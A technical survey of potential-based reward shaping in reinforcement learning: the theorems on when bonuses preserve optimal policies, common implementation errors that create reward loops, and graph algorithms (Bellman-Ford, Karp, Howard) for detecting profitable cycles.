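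Part of a bonus that fails the test may still be harmless. Jenner and colleagues prove that any reward on a finite graph splits uniquely into a gradient and a remainder whose discounted flow into each state equals its flow out. On Klassen's track without discounting, the bonus of 3 for each forward move splits into a gradient that gives 1.5 for a forward move and −1.5 for a backward move, and a remainder that gives 1.5 for a move in either direction. The gradient sums to zero over a lap between s1 and s2, so the entire gain of 3 comes from the remainder. A designer can therefore keep the guidance without rewarding the loop by using only the gradient.

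### Why other bonuses carry no such guarantee

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, which the online notes *Inverse RL* state in full. If a bonus is not potential-based, then for some transition probabilities and some task reward, no policy that is optimal with the bonus is optimal without it. The proof assumes that the designer knows nothing about the dynamics, so any action in any state might lead to any other state.

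This means that every other bonus could change the best policy in some task, not that it does so in every task. In the four-state example with γ = 0.95, the bonus of 1 for each step closer leaves the best policy unchanged when the reward for reaching G is 10, because the direct route is still worth more than circling. If the reward for reaching G is only 5, the direct route is worth 7.37, less than circling, so the agent circles.

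The assumption of complete ignorance is also unrealistic. A designer may not know where the walls of a grid are, but knows that no move takes the agent from one corner to the opposite one. Jenner and colleagues show that such knowledge often doesn't make more bonuses safe. They replace the assumption with a much weaker one, *distinguishing actions*, which requires that if the agent might move from state s to either of two states, it has different actions that could lead to them. A state with only one action, whose outcome depends on chance, violates this condition.

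The argument begins with a task whose reward is always zero. Every policy is optimal in that task, so a bonus that preserves the set of optimal policies must leave all policies tied. Now take two endless paths from the same state. Because of the distinguishing actions, there is an environment consistent with what the designer knows in which the agent can follow either path. The two paths must therefore have the same total bonus. This holds for any two such paths, so the bonus is conservative and is therefore the gradient of a potential.

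Shaping should preserve ties between policies because a bonus that breaks a tie can make the agent prefer the worse policy once a task reward is added. Suppose two paths tie on task reward, but the first earns more in bonuses. If the second path then gains a task reward smaller than the difference in bonuses, the agent should take the second path, but the bonuses still make it prefer the first. In the four-state example at γ = 0.95, the bonus for steps closer earns the agent 10.26 for circling and 2.85 for taking the direct route, a gap of 7.40. The agent therefore keeps circling for any reward at G worth less than 7.40 after discounting, including the reward of 5, which is worth 4.51.

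Every action in the four-state graph has only one possible outcome, so the graph has distinguishing actions. This means that even a designer who has the complete graph must use a potential-based bonus to be safe for every task reward. Other bonuses can be safe only if the designer also knows something about the task reward, or if the transitions are random and the designer knows their probabilities.

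### Shaping as a choice of starting values

Wiewiora found another explanation for why agents cannot exploit a potential-based bonus. Many agents learn by keeping a table of estimated Q-values. After each move from s to s′, a Q-learning agent compares its estimate for the action it took with the reward it received plus γ times its highest estimate for s′. The difference is called the error, and the agent changes its estimate by a fraction of it.

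Wiewiora compared two learning agents. One receives a potential-based bonus, and the other receives no bonus but starts with Φ(s) added to all its value estimates for each state s. If both have the same experiences, their estimates change by the same amounts throughout training.

The proof is by induction. At the start, neither agent has changed its estimates. If the changes have been equal so far, each estimate of the agent without the bonus is higher than the other agent's by the potential of the state. When this agent moves from s to s′, its higher estimates for s′ add γΦ(s′) to its error, and its higher estimate for s subtracts Φ(s). The other agent's error includes the bonus, which is also γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). The two errors are therefore equal, so the next changes are equal too.

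In the four-state example at γ = 0.99, suppose both agents correct half of each error. On the first move from A to B, the agent with the bonus has an error of 1.02 and raises its estimate for A from 0 to 0.51. The agent without it starts at −3 for A and −2 for B. Its error is 0.99 × (−2) + 3 = 1.02, so its estimate for A rises from −3 to −2.49, which is still 3 below the other agent's.

Compare an agent trained with shaping to one whose estimates start at the potential. In any given state, their estimates differ by the same amount for every action. This difference doesn't affect agents that choose by comparing actions, whether they always take the best-looking action, occasionally take a random one, or favour actions according to how much better they look. After the same experiences, both agents choose their next actions with the same probabilities. Wiewiora notes that the result extends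 to several related learning algorithms, including Sarsa, which learns from the action the agent actually takes next. The potential therefore acts like an initial guess that experience gradually corrects, so an agent can't collect it repeatedly by circling.

The equivalence also explains how a potential can slow training without changing its goal. Wiewiora cites earlier work on tasks where the agent has to reach a goal. If the estimates start below their true values, the time to first reach the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If they start high enough in a deterministic environment, it grows only polynomially, because the estimates for actions the agent has tried fall and it then tries others. Using minus the distance to G as the potential starts the estimates too low, at −3 for A compared with a true value of 9.80, but this does little damage in such a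 small graph. If the agent without the bonus goes back from B to A after its first move, its estimate for going back falls from −2 to −2.23 while its estimate for going on to C stays at −2, so it will go on to C the next time it is at B.

The ideal guess is the true value of each state, which is the return an optimal policy would get from there. Klassen points out that with this potential, every state has an optimal value of 0 in the task with the bonus. In the four-state example, the moves from A to B, B to C and C to G each give a reward of 0, and the move back from B to A gives −0.20. The agent can therefore identify the better move from the immediate reward alone. Designers can try to approximate the true state values, but if they knew them exactly, they would not need to train the agent.

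Klassen describes two approximations from the 1999 paper. In a grid where each attempted move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction, the potential is minus a rough estimate of the number of steps remaining, which is the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. In a second grid, the agent must pick up four flags in order before going to the goal. If a direct trip to the goal takes about t steps, the potential starts at −0.9t and rises by 0.2t with each flag. The state records which flags the agent has, so returning to the place where it found one earns no second bonus.

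For a task with a manageable number of states, Wiewiora recommends setting the agent's initial estimates instead of changing the reward. Continuous states, such as the position and speed of a bicycle, can't be listed in a table with an initial estimate for each. A bonus may still be useful in that case, because the designer can compute it from any function of the state, even one that the agent's estimates could not represent.

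### Which reward changes preserve what

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, took many objects that depend on a reward, including optimal policies, and worked out exactly which changes to the reward preserve each one. They originally wanted to know how much a learning algorithm can infer about a person's reward from the person's behaviour, but their results also apply when a designer changes a reward deliberately. They assume a known environment with a fixed γ below 1.

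| What depends on the reward | Changes that preserve it |
|---|---|
| Returns of complete runs | Potential-based shaping with Φ = 0 in every starting state |
| Preferences between gambles over complete runs | Potential-based shaping with the same Φ in every starting state; multiplying all rewards by a positive number |
| Q-values | Redistribution between the random outcomes of an action |
| Policies that choose better actions more often, but not always | Any potential-based shaping; redistribution |
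| The set of optimal policies | All of the above, and any other change that keeps exactly the same actions optimal |

(Changing the reward for an impossible transition affects none of these.)

Potential-based shaping is absent from the row for Q-values because it subtracts Φ(s) from each of them. It preserves the differences between actions in the same state, and the policies in the next row depend only on those differences. Shaping may also change the ranking of two unfinished runs that stopped in different states, because the return after n steps includes γⁿΦ(sₙ).

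The last row covers many changes that aren't potential-based. In the four-state example, a penalty of 5 for moving from B back to A leaves the direct route optimal because going back was already the wrong choice. Such a change is safe only if the designer knows which actions are best, which is what training is supposed to find out. Skalse and colleagues add that practical algorithms often fail to find an optimal policy, so it may be wise to preserve the ranking of all policies, not only which ones are optimal. They leave open exactly which changes do this. Potential-based shaping is one of them, since it changes every policy's average return by the same amount. Jenner and colleagues prove that, for a bonus that has to be safe with every task reward, preserving the optimal policies is equivalent to preserving the whole ranking.

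Redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. Suppose pulling a lever sends the agent to the left or right room with equal probability, and the designer adds 1 for the left room and −1 for the right. The average bonus is 0, so the Q-values don't change. But if a lever in another building sends the agent left 60% of the time, each pull earns 0.2 on average, and an agent that can keep returning to the lever may have a loop worth exploiting. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever an action's probabilities differ between two environments, a redistribution that is harmless in one can give the action any average reward in the other. A potential-based bonus remains safe when the probabilities change, because the telescoping sum doesn't contain them.

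## Where the guarantee stops

A potential-based bonus is safe for any task reward and any transition probabilities because its terms cancel along the agent's path. They cancel only if the potential is 0 where an episode ends, the bonus uses the agent's own discount factor, and the potential the agent gains on entering a state is the same one it gives up on leaving. A small coding error can break any of these conditions, and some errors bring back the loops that the formula should prevent. Even a correct bonus only leaves the best policies unchanged and doesn't ensure that an agent finds one.

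### Where an episode ends

Over an episode of n moves, the discounted bonuses add up to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). Every policy starts from the same s₀, so the second term can't favour one policy over another. The first term can, because it depends on where and when the episode ends, and the agent influences both. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) illustrates this with a state of potential 0 that has two exits that both end the episode.

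| Exit | Task reward | Potential | Task reward plus bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| g1 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000γ |
| g2 | 100 | 10 | 100 + 10γ |

The agent should leave by g2, but g1 gives more reward whenever γ is above 10/99 (about 0.10). If both exits have a potential of 0, both bonuses are 0 and g2 is the better choice again.

Grześ had earlier proposed leaving out the bonus for the last move. That isn't enough, because the sum then ends with the potential of the last state before the exit, which could have the same misleading values. Setting the terminal potential to 0 works because the final move then subtracts whatever potential the agent has built up.

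A wrong terminal potential can also make an agent circle. In the four-state example with γ = 0.99 and a reward of 10 at G, suppose the designer gets a sign wrong and assigns 0 to A, −4 to B, −8 to C and −12 to G. The direct route is then worth 9.80 − 11.64 = −1.84, while circling between A and B is worth 0. Changing only G's potential to 0 raises the direct route's value to 9.80, even though the potentials of B and C still have the wrong sign.

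If there is no discounting and every policy eventually reaches a goal, the potential at the goals can be any constant, as long as all goals share it. This is why Klassen's potential of 9 at the goal was harmless. With discounting, the shared potential counts for less the later the agent arrives, so a positive potential rewards arriving sooner and a negative one rewards arriving later.

Grześ applies the same condition to episodes that a time limit cuts off. The state where the episode is cut off needs a potential of 0 in that episode, but it can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar left the potential unchanged at their limit of 324 steps. At γ = 0.99, the leftover term is then at most about 4% of the largest potential. With a limit of 20 steps, the bound would be 82%, so leaving the potential unchanged is only reasonable for long episodes.

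### Mismatched discount factors

In the four-state example with potentials of −3 at A and −2 at B, the bonuses on a lap between A and B sum to 0.05 at γ = 0.99, which is harmless as long as the agent discounts too. If the designer computes the bonuses with γ = 0.99 but the agent adds up its rewards without discounting, nothing offsets the 0.05 gained per lap. The direct route yields 13.03, including the 10 at the goal, so circling yields more after 261 laps. With no time limit, the agent can exploit the loop however large the goal reward is.

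Khabibullaev and Dandekar split the bonus into two parts that show where the 0.05 comes from:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = [Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] − (1 − γ)Φ(s′).

The part in square brackets sums to zero around any loop. The remaining term gives the agent 0.01 times its distance to the goal on every step, here 0.02 for entering B and 0.03 for entering A, so it earns more by staying farther away. If it could stand still at A, it would earn 0.03 per step, more than it earns by circling. Positive potentials reverse the sign of this term, so every extra step adds a penalty and the agent may prefer a nearby exit to a better one farther away.

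The opposite mistake is to leave γ out of the bonus while the agent discounts. Suppose A, B and C all have a potential of 20 and G has 0. Circling between A and B then earns no bonus, while entering G gives a bonus of −20 and a reward of only 10. With γ = 0.99, finishing is worth −9.80 and circling is worth 0, so the agent never finishes. The correct formula subtracts 0.2 for each move between states with a potential of 20. Over an endless loop, these penalties add up to 20 after discounting, and finishing is again better by 9.80.

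### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to revise the potential as the agent learns, for instance because a program estimates it from the agent's experience. The original theorem covers only fixed potentials. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, extended it by recording when the agent visits each state:

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t),

where t is the time the agent arrived in s and t′ the time it arrives in s′. The potential on leaving a state is thus the one that applied on arrival, even if the designer has changed it since. The same number appears twice with opposite signs, and the sum telescopes as before.

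Using the latest potential for both terms would break the guarantee. Suppose there is no discounting, and B's potential is 5 when the agent arrives and 1 when it leaves. Arriving adds 5 to the shaping reward and leaving subtracts only 1, so the agent gains 4. If B's potential recovers before the next visit, the agent can gain another 4.

Devlin and Kudenko tested their rule in a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps. One group of agents received a new random potential between 0 and 50 for every state they entered. Another received a random potential between 0 and the current distance to the goal, which tended to draw them away from it. Neither potential ever stabilised. Over 100 repetitions of 1,000 episodes, agents in both groups still learned the shortest route, though more slowly than agents without a bonus. This contradicted an earlier view that a potential must stabilise before the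 agent can. It also showed a limit of Wiewiora's equivalence, since no choice of starting estimates can account for later changes in the potential.

Bahrpeyma restates the result with its conditions. The agent must discount, and the potentials must stay within fixed bounds throughout training. In tasks that end, the terminal potential must not depend on the agent's last action. The agent's state must also include whatever the potential depends on. A potential that follows a timetable needs only a clock, and one that depends on visit counts needs the counts. If the potential depends on the agent's own value estimates, the guarantee applies to a much larger process that includes the learner itself, and Bahrpeyma warns that invariance in the original task doesn't follow. (Potentials over whole histories matter for language agents, which a later section covers.)

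Many agents store past transitions and learn from each one several times, which also creates a problem. If the program updates the arrival potential of a stored transition but keeps the old departure potential, the terms no longer cancel. Recomputing both with the current potential gives a valid fixed-potential bonus at that moment, but the next update to the potential changes the rewards the agent must learn.

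*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) takes this approach. Their program shows pairs of images to a vision language model, asks which is closer to completing the task, and trains a potential on the answers. The potential is 0 in terminal states and otherwise lies between 0 and 0.9, below the goal reward of 1. After each round of training, the program recomputes the stored bonuses. Müller and Kudenko argue that wrong answers can therefore only slow learning, not make the final policy worse, which lets them use a small, cheap model. They are right about the best policy, but Bahrpeyma notes that the theorem doesn't address whether an agent reaches that policy while its rewards keep changing.

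### Turning advice into a potential

People often know which actions to encourage but not what number to give each state. Harutyunyan and colleagues wanted designers to be able to write such advice as an ordinary bonus, R†, and have the agent convert it into a potential. They gave a potential to each pair of state and action, and looked for one that satisfied

γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = R†(s, a).

Rearranging gives Φ(s, a) = −R†(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′), which is the equation for Q-values when the reward is −R†. The agent can therefore learn Φ as a second table of Q-values, with the negated advice as the reward, and use the successive estimates as a changing potential. On the 20 by 20 grid where the raw bonus had trapped agents in a loop, agents with the converted bonus learned faster than those without advice.

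Harutyunyan and colleagues believed that this method preserved the best policy as long as Φ started at 0, but Behboudian and colleagues found an error in the proof. The bonuses from time t onwards add up to minus the potential at time t, so they shift the agent's Q-values by the current estimate, Φₜ(s, a), not the initial 0. This shift differs between actions, so it can change which one looks best. If the potential depended only on the state, the values of all actions in a state would shift equally and keep their ranking.

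The conversion can change the best policy because it reproduces the advice it is given. Harutyunyan and colleagues showed that once the second table settles, the converted bonus equals R† on average. The agent then maximises the task reward plus the raw advice, including any loops in it. By the converse theorem from the previous section, no conversion can both reproduce arbitrary advice and always preserve the best policy.

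Behboudian and colleagues demonstrated the failure on a four-cell grid. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 1, and the advice added 1 for each move away from it. At γ = 0.3, stepping away from the goal and back forever yields 1/(1 − 0.3²) = 1.10 in raw advice, slightly more than finishing. Agents with the converted advice did not settle on the shortest route, even with more exploration.

Adding Φₜ back whenever the agent compares actions corrects the error, and with this change agents found the shortest route despite the bad advice. But when the advice was good, they learned more slowly than agents that received no advice. Positive advice pushes Φ further and further below 0, so the latest Φ is lower than the values used in earlier bonuses. Adding it back then penalises the actions that the advice recommends.

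The team's alternative, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), leaves the reward alone. The agent learns one table, Q, from the task reward and another, Φ, from the negated advice, and it favours the action with the highest

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a).

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches 0. After that, the advice has no influence, and the agent can converge to the best policy for the task. PIES worked on the small grid despite the bad advice. With good advice, it sped up learning on the 20 by 20 grid and in the pole-balancing task.

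However, Behboudian and colleagues tuned C to the quality of the advice. On the small grid, the best value was 5 for bad advice and 50 for good advice. A designer who doesn't know how good the advice is must guess C. An agent may also still circle until the weight has fallen far enough.

### Same best policy, different learning

In their navigation study, Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured how much a bonus can affect learning when it leaves the best policy essentially unchanged. They trained 160 agents, ten for each combination of task, view and reward, with PPO, a widely used algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. They registered the main comparisons before the runs. Each agent had to cross a 9 by 9 grid through the only gap in a line of wall or lava. It had no memory and saw only a patch of 7 by 7 or 5 by 5 cells. One potential was minus the straight-line distance to the goal,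 and the other was minus the length of the shortest path around obstacles. The table gives the average success rate over three million steps of training.

| Obstacle and view | No bonus | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7 by 7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Lava, 5 by 5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Wall, 7 by 7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Wall, 5 by 5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

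The shortest-path potential helped where agents had trouble finding the gap in the lava. Its advantage over no bonus was borderline with the larger view (p = 0.0499) and clearer with the smaller one (p = 0.007). The straight-line potential never clearly helped, and it slowed learning in the wall task with the smaller view (p = 0.002).

The same study included the 20 agents that received a one-sided bonus and never learned the task. Khabibullaev and Dandekar prove that such a bonus, which rewards every rise in a potential and doesn't penalize falls, gives a positive reward on every loop along which the potential changes. A loop ends where it began, so its total rise equals its total fall, and the bonus per lap is half their sum. If the potential rises by 0.3 and falls by 0.3, the bonus is 0.3 per lap, whatever the shape of the loop.

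The potential-based bonuses had their own side effect of rewarding agents for stepping into lava. Both potentials were negative but had to be 0 in terminal states such as lava, so stepping into it gave a bonus. Halfway to the goal, the straight-line potential gave 0.5 for stepping into lava and at most about 0.12 for a step in the right direction. Over a whole episode, the discounted bonuses add up to the same total whether the agent dies or succeeds, so dying is never the best policy. Early in training, though, agents responded to the immediate reward. With the larger view, 53% of episodes in the first 500,000 steps ended in lava under the straight-line potential, compared with 29% under the shortest-path potential and 23% without a bonus.

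Some agents looped under a bonus that should make looping pointless. In the wall task with the small view, three of the ten agents with the shortest-path potential never learned to reach the goal. Their undiscounted reward was 2.51 to 2.77 when they ran out of time, compared with 2.11 to 2.14 for an episode that reached the goal. A reward for distance, which causes loops when discount factors don't match, can't alone explain this. Khabibullaev and Dandekar found that two of ten agents still never learned after they turned that reward into a penalty by adding 1 to the potential of every non-terminal state. They suggest that the small view may have kept agents from estimating values that depend on their position, or that the algorithm's rescaling of rewards may have interfered, but they tested neither idea.

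Adding a constant to a potential can greatly affect how an agent learns. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) examines the first time an agent tries an action. If all its estimates start at Q₀, the estimate for that action rises only if the reward plus the bonus exceeds (1 − γ)Q₀. When the potential is too high or too low, every move can fall on the same side of this threshold, so the agent either abandons good moves or keeps repeating bad ones. Adding a constant c to all non-terminal potentials changes each bonus between non-terminal states by −(1 − γ)c, which can put good moves above the threshold and bad moves below it.

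Three starting estimates were each tested with several shifts in a grid where only the goal gave a reward. Only the shift that matched the starting estimate led to the best route within 250,000 steps. The effect also appeared with neural networks in Mountain Car, where a car must rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. The networks solved it reliably with only two of the shifts tested.

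The remedy, a shift in the potentials, could itself cause a loop. When every step in the grid gave a reward of −1, the matching shift lowered the non-terminal potentials by about 20. Ending an episode anywhere then gave about 20 extra reward, even when the time limit ended it. Some agents kept moving back and forth around a place where the time limit had ended an earlier episode. Müller and Kudenko expect such agents to escape eventually, but in those runs the agents did not learn the task in the time available.

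When several agents learn together, a bonus can change the final outcome. Devlin and Kudenko proved that their changing potentials preserve the *Nash equilibria*, the combinations of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own, but the agents may still reach a different equilibrium than they would without the bonus. In one two-player game, the agents could take a safe reward of 5 or try to coordinate, which earned 10 if their choices matched and −10 if they didn't. Without a bonus, they learned to coordinate less than 10% of the time. With random potentials they did so more often, and they never settled on the losing outcome. The potentials contained no useful advice, so the improvement came from a change in how the agents explored.

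### When designers accept a biased bonus

Designers often use bonuses without any guarantee. Bahrpeyma's example is novelty bonuses, which reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar states and remain common although they can change the best policy. The case for them is that an agent that never finds the goal gains little from rewards that would have favoured the right policy. Correcting a bonus can also remove its benefit, as happened with the converted advice. Bahrpeyma reports that on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with very sparse rewards, early potential-based corrections to novelty bonuses did no better than exploration without a bonus.

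The harm from a biased bonus depends on the task. In pole-balancing, the raw bonus rewarded pushing the cart in the direction the pole was leaning, so an agent that held the pole perfectly upright would receive none of it. That bias did little damage, but the one-sided bonus in the navigation study kept every agent from reaching the goal.

A bias that fades, as in PIES, can leave the final policy unchanged. A permanent bias is harder to justify unless the designer has checked that no loop it creates yields more reward than the task. If the whole environment graph is known, an algorithm can do that check exactly.

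## Finding profitable loops in a known graph

If the designer can list every state and transition, and no transition depends on chance, the environment is a graph with a reward on each arrow. Computer scientists have had exact methods since the 1950s for checking whether any loop in such a graph yields a net gain in reward.

Take a graph with three states and four arrows.

| Arrow | Reward |
|---|---|
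| P to Q | +3 |
| Q to P | −3 |
| Q to R | −1 |
| R to P | −1 |

The loop P→Q→R→P has a total reward of 1 and a cycle mean of 1/3, although none of these rewards looks wrong by itself. Moving from P to Q gives a reward of 3, and returning through R gives a total of −2. Returning directly gives −3, so moving back and forth between P and Q yields a net reward of 0.

A designer can check every loop by hand in a graph with three states. But a graph with ten states and an arrow from each to every other has 90 arrows and 1,112,073 loops that visit no state twice, so a usable test has to work without listing them.

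### The Bellman–Ford test

The Bellman–Ford algorithm finds the routes through a graph with the lowest total weight. To use it on rewards, the designer reverses every sign, so that a reward of 3 becomes a weight of −3 and a positive reward cycle becomes a negative cycle. Some routes then have no lowest total because, as Quanta Magazine's *Finally, a Fast Algorithm for Shortest Paths on Negative Graphs* explains, a traveller can always reduce the total by taking another lap before heading for the destination. Bellman–Ford has to detect negative cycles to handle such routes, so a designer can run it just to detect them.

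The algorithm gives each state a label, initially 0, and works in rounds. In each round it goes through all the arrows. For an arrow from u to v, it adds the arrow's cost to u's label from the previous round, and if the result is lower than v's label, it becomes v's new label. After k rounds, the label of a state is the lowest cost of any walk of at most k arrows that ends there. (A walk may pass through the same state more than once.)

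If a graph with n states has no negative cycle, a walk with the lowest total weight never needs to visit a state twice. It therefore needs at most n − 1 arrows, so no label can fall after round n − 1. If a label does fall in round n (round 3 here), the graph has a negative cycle.

| After round | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | −3 | −2 |
| 3 | −1 | −3 | −2 |

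P's label falls in round 3, so the graph contains a profitable loop. The designer finds it by tracing the label back. P's new label came from R, R's came from Q, and Q's came from P, so the loop is P→Q→R→P.

In a larger graph with n states, the trace back from round n has n arrows and so makes n + 1 visits, which means it visits at least one state twice. The part between the two visits is a loop, and its cost must be negative, because removing it would leave a shorter walk to the same final state, and no shorter walk had reached so low a total by round n − 1.

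Each of the n rounds checks all m arrows, so the running time grows at most in proportion to m times n, written O(mn). The 20 by 20 grid of Harutyunyan and colleagues has 400 cells and 1,520 arrows between neighbours, which makes 608,000 checks, and a computer can do these in well under a second. To find only loops that the agent can reach, the designer initially labels the starting state 0 and all other states infinity.

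### Potentials as a proof that no loop pays

When the labels stop falling, they also prove that the graph has no positive reward cycle. The theorem behind this, which Tibor Gallai published in 1958, says that a graph has no positive reward cycle exactly when its states can have potentials Φ such that every arrow from u to v, with reward r, satisfies

r + Φ(v) − Φ(u) ≤ 0.

The left-hand side is the arrow's *adjusted reward*. Around any loop the potentials cancel, as they do in an undiscounted shaping bonus, so the adjusted rewards add up to the loop's total reward. If no adjusted reward is positive, the total can't be positive either, which proves one direction of the result.

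For the other direction, suppose no loop has a positive total. Let B(v) be the largest total reward of any walk that ends at v, counting a walk with no arrows as 0. This number is finite because going round a loop never increases a total. Extending the best walk to u by the arrow from u to v gives a walk that ends at v, so B(u) + r is at most B(v). Setting Φ = −B turns this into the inequality above. Bellman–Ford computes −B(v), so its final labels can serve as the potentials.

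*Newton Steps are Faster for Linear Complementarity Problems* (2026) uses a version of Gallai's theorem in which the weights along a loop multiply, as exchange rates do when a trader changes money through several currencies. Its condition is that the weights along any loop multiply to at most 1. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums and gives the theorem above.

Raising the charge on the arrow from R to P from 1 to 3 removes the profit in the three-state example. Bellman–Ford then stops with labels of 0 at P, −3 at Q and −2 at R.

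| Arrow | Reward | Change in potential | Adjusted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| P to Q | +3 | −3 | 0 |
| Q to P | −3 | +3 | 0 |
| Q to R | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| R to P | −3 | +2 | −1 |

Anyone can confirm this result by checking four sums, without rerunning the algorithm. The opposite result, that a profitable loop exists, is just as easy to check, since a single loop with a positive total proves it.

### How the certificate relates to shaping

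The adjusted reward is the original reward plus an undiscounted potential-based bonus, which cannot create or remove a positive cycle. In the table, the bonus redistributes each loop's total over its arrows so that the total's sign is obvious.

Gallai's condition is weaker than the loop test for a potential-based bonus, which requires every loop to sum to exactly zero. Gallai's condition also allows loops that lose reward, so a bonus can meet it and still change the best policy. For example, a penalty of 100 for moving from Q to R creates no profitable loop, but it might keep the agent away from a goal beyond R.

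A designer can run the test on the bonus alone or on the task reward and the bonus together. If the bonus passes alone, it is safe to add to any task reward that has no positive cycle on the same graph, because each loop's combined total is the sum of two numbers that are zero or less. A bonus that fails alone may still pass together with the task reward. On Klassen's track, a bonus of 1.5 for each forward move would add 1.5 per lap, but the task reward for the lap's two moves is -2, so the total would be -0.5.

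Many potentials can prove the same result. Another valid choice for Φ(u) is the largest total reward an agent starting at u can still collect if it can stop at any time. This is close to the ideal shaping potential, the true value of the state.

### Karp's algorithm for the best average

Bellman–Ford finds a profitable loop, but not necessarily the best one. For an agent that maximises its long-run average reward, the best loop is the one with the largest cycle mean. Richard Karp published an algorithm in 1978 for finding this loop.

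The designer picks a starting state from which the agent can reach all the others. For each number of steps k from 0 to n, the algorithm records F(k, v), the largest total reward of any walk from the start to v with exactly k arrows. It computes each row of the table from the row above. The table below uses P as the starting state, with a dash where no walk of that length exists.

| Steps k | P | Q | R |
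|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | – |
| 1 | – | 3 | – |
| 2 | 0 | – | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | – |

In the last row, the 1 under P comes from R, since 2 − 1 = 1. The largest cycle mean is then

max over v of [ min over k < n of (F(n, v) − F(k, v)) / (n − k) ].

For P, the fractions are (1 − 0)/3 = 1/3 from the zero-step row and (1 − 0)/1 = 1 from the two-step row, so the minimum is 1/3. For Q, the only fraction is (3 − 3)/2 = 0. R is excluded because it has no entry in the last row. The maximum of these minimums is 1/3, and the three-step walk that produced P's entry is the loop through R.

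Subtracting the largest cycle mean from every reward lowers every cycle mean by that amount. It also lowers every fraction in the formula by the same amount, because a total over k steps falls by k times as much. To prove the formula, it's therefore enough to show that it gives 0 when the largest cycle mean is 0.

In that case no loop has a positive total, so a walk with fewer than n steps achieves the best total for reaching each state. A walk with exactly n steps can't do better, so the smallest fraction for every state is zero or less. For at least one state it is exactly zero. A best walk to a state on a loop that sums to zero can continue round the loop until it has n steps, and it will still be a best walk to the state where it stops. If there were a better walk to that state, following it and then completing the lap would give a better walk to the first state, which is impossible.

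Nishida (2026), in *An Algorithm for Linear Parametric Minimum Cycle Mean Problem*, gives the running time of Karp's method as O(mn), the same as for Bellman–Ford, and notes that it always takes that long. Another method, by Young and colleagues, subtracts the same number t from every reward. It starts with t large enough that every loop loses reward, then lowers t until some loop sums to zero. That value of t is the largest cycle mean. The method's worst case is slightly slower, at O(mn + n² log n), but Young and colleagues suggest an expected time of O(m + n log n). It was also the fastest of six algorithms in an experiment that Nishida cites.

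Nishida's own algorithm, designed with scheduling in mind, handles rewards that depend on an adjustable number. In reward design, this number could be the weight w on a bonus. Suppose each step carries a penalty of 1, and the four rewards in the example are bonuses that the designer multiplies by w. The loop through R then yields w − 3 per lap, so it's profitable only when w is above 3. In a larger graph, different loops may be best at different weights. The algorithm finds every weight at which the best loop changes, in O((m + n log n)n²W) time, where the bonuses are whole numbers with absolute value at most W. The designer can use this to find how strong a bonus can be before a loop becomes profitable.

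### Howard's policy iteration

Ronald Howard's 1960 method improves a policy step by step. In a deterministic graph, a policy picks one arrow from each state, so an agent that follows it eventually repeats a single loop forever. That loop's mean reward per step is the *gain* of every state that leads to it.

Two states with the same gain can still differ in what the agent collects on the way. The *bias* b measures this difference. For the arrow from u to v that the policy picks, with reward r and gain g,

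b(u) = r − g + b(v),

where one state on the loop has a bias of 0. Dorfman and Zwick (2026), in *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them*, use equations of this kind for games between two players, and note that the version with one player is essentially the problem of finding the best cycle mean.

In each round, the algorithm first computes the gain and bias of every state under the current policy. Then, for each state, it switches to an arrow that leads to a higher gain if there is one. If not, it switches to an arrow with the same gain and a higher value of r − g + b(v), if one exists. When it can't make either switch at any state, the policy is optimal.

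In the example, only Q has more than one outgoing arrow. Suppose the algorithm starts with the arrow from Q to P. The loop P→Q→P has a gain of 0, and the biases are 0 at P, −3 at Q and −1 at R. From Q, going to P has a value of −3 and going to R has a value of −1 + (−1) = −2, so the algorithm switches to the arrow to R. The gain is now 1/3, and the biases are 0 at P, −8/3 at Q and −4/3 at R. Switching back to P would give Q a value of −3 − 1/3 = −10/3, which is less than −8/3, so the algorithm stops.

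The final biases also certify that no loop has a mean above 1/3, because setting Φ = b and subtracting 1/3 from each reward leaves no adjusted reward above zero. *Strongly Polynomial Parallel Work-Depth Tradeoffs for Directed SSSP* (2025) uses the same kind of proof to bound a loop's total reward divided by its duration when arrows take different amounts of time, as they do when some of an agent's actions last longer than others.

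A round of Howard's method takes O(m) time, but the number of rounds is harder to bound. Each new policy is better than the last, so the method never repeats a policy and must stop. However, the number of possible policies can grow exponentially with the number of states. Thomas Dueholm Hansen and Uri Zwick reported in 2010 that nobody had proved a polynomial bound for this use of the method, although it works extremely well in experiments. They also built graphs on which it needs on the order of n² rounds.

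### What a flagged loop leaves open

A discounting agent won't necessarily choose a loop with a positive total over the goal. Starting from P and circling through R forever is worth 34.7 at γ = 0.99 but only 4.8 at γ = 0.9. If reaching the goal from P is worth 20, the loop is exploitable only at the higher discount factor. Bellman–Ford would also flag the harmless laps under a correct discounted shaping bonus, and it would miss the loop on Georgiev and colleagues' line that is exploitable even though it loses reward.

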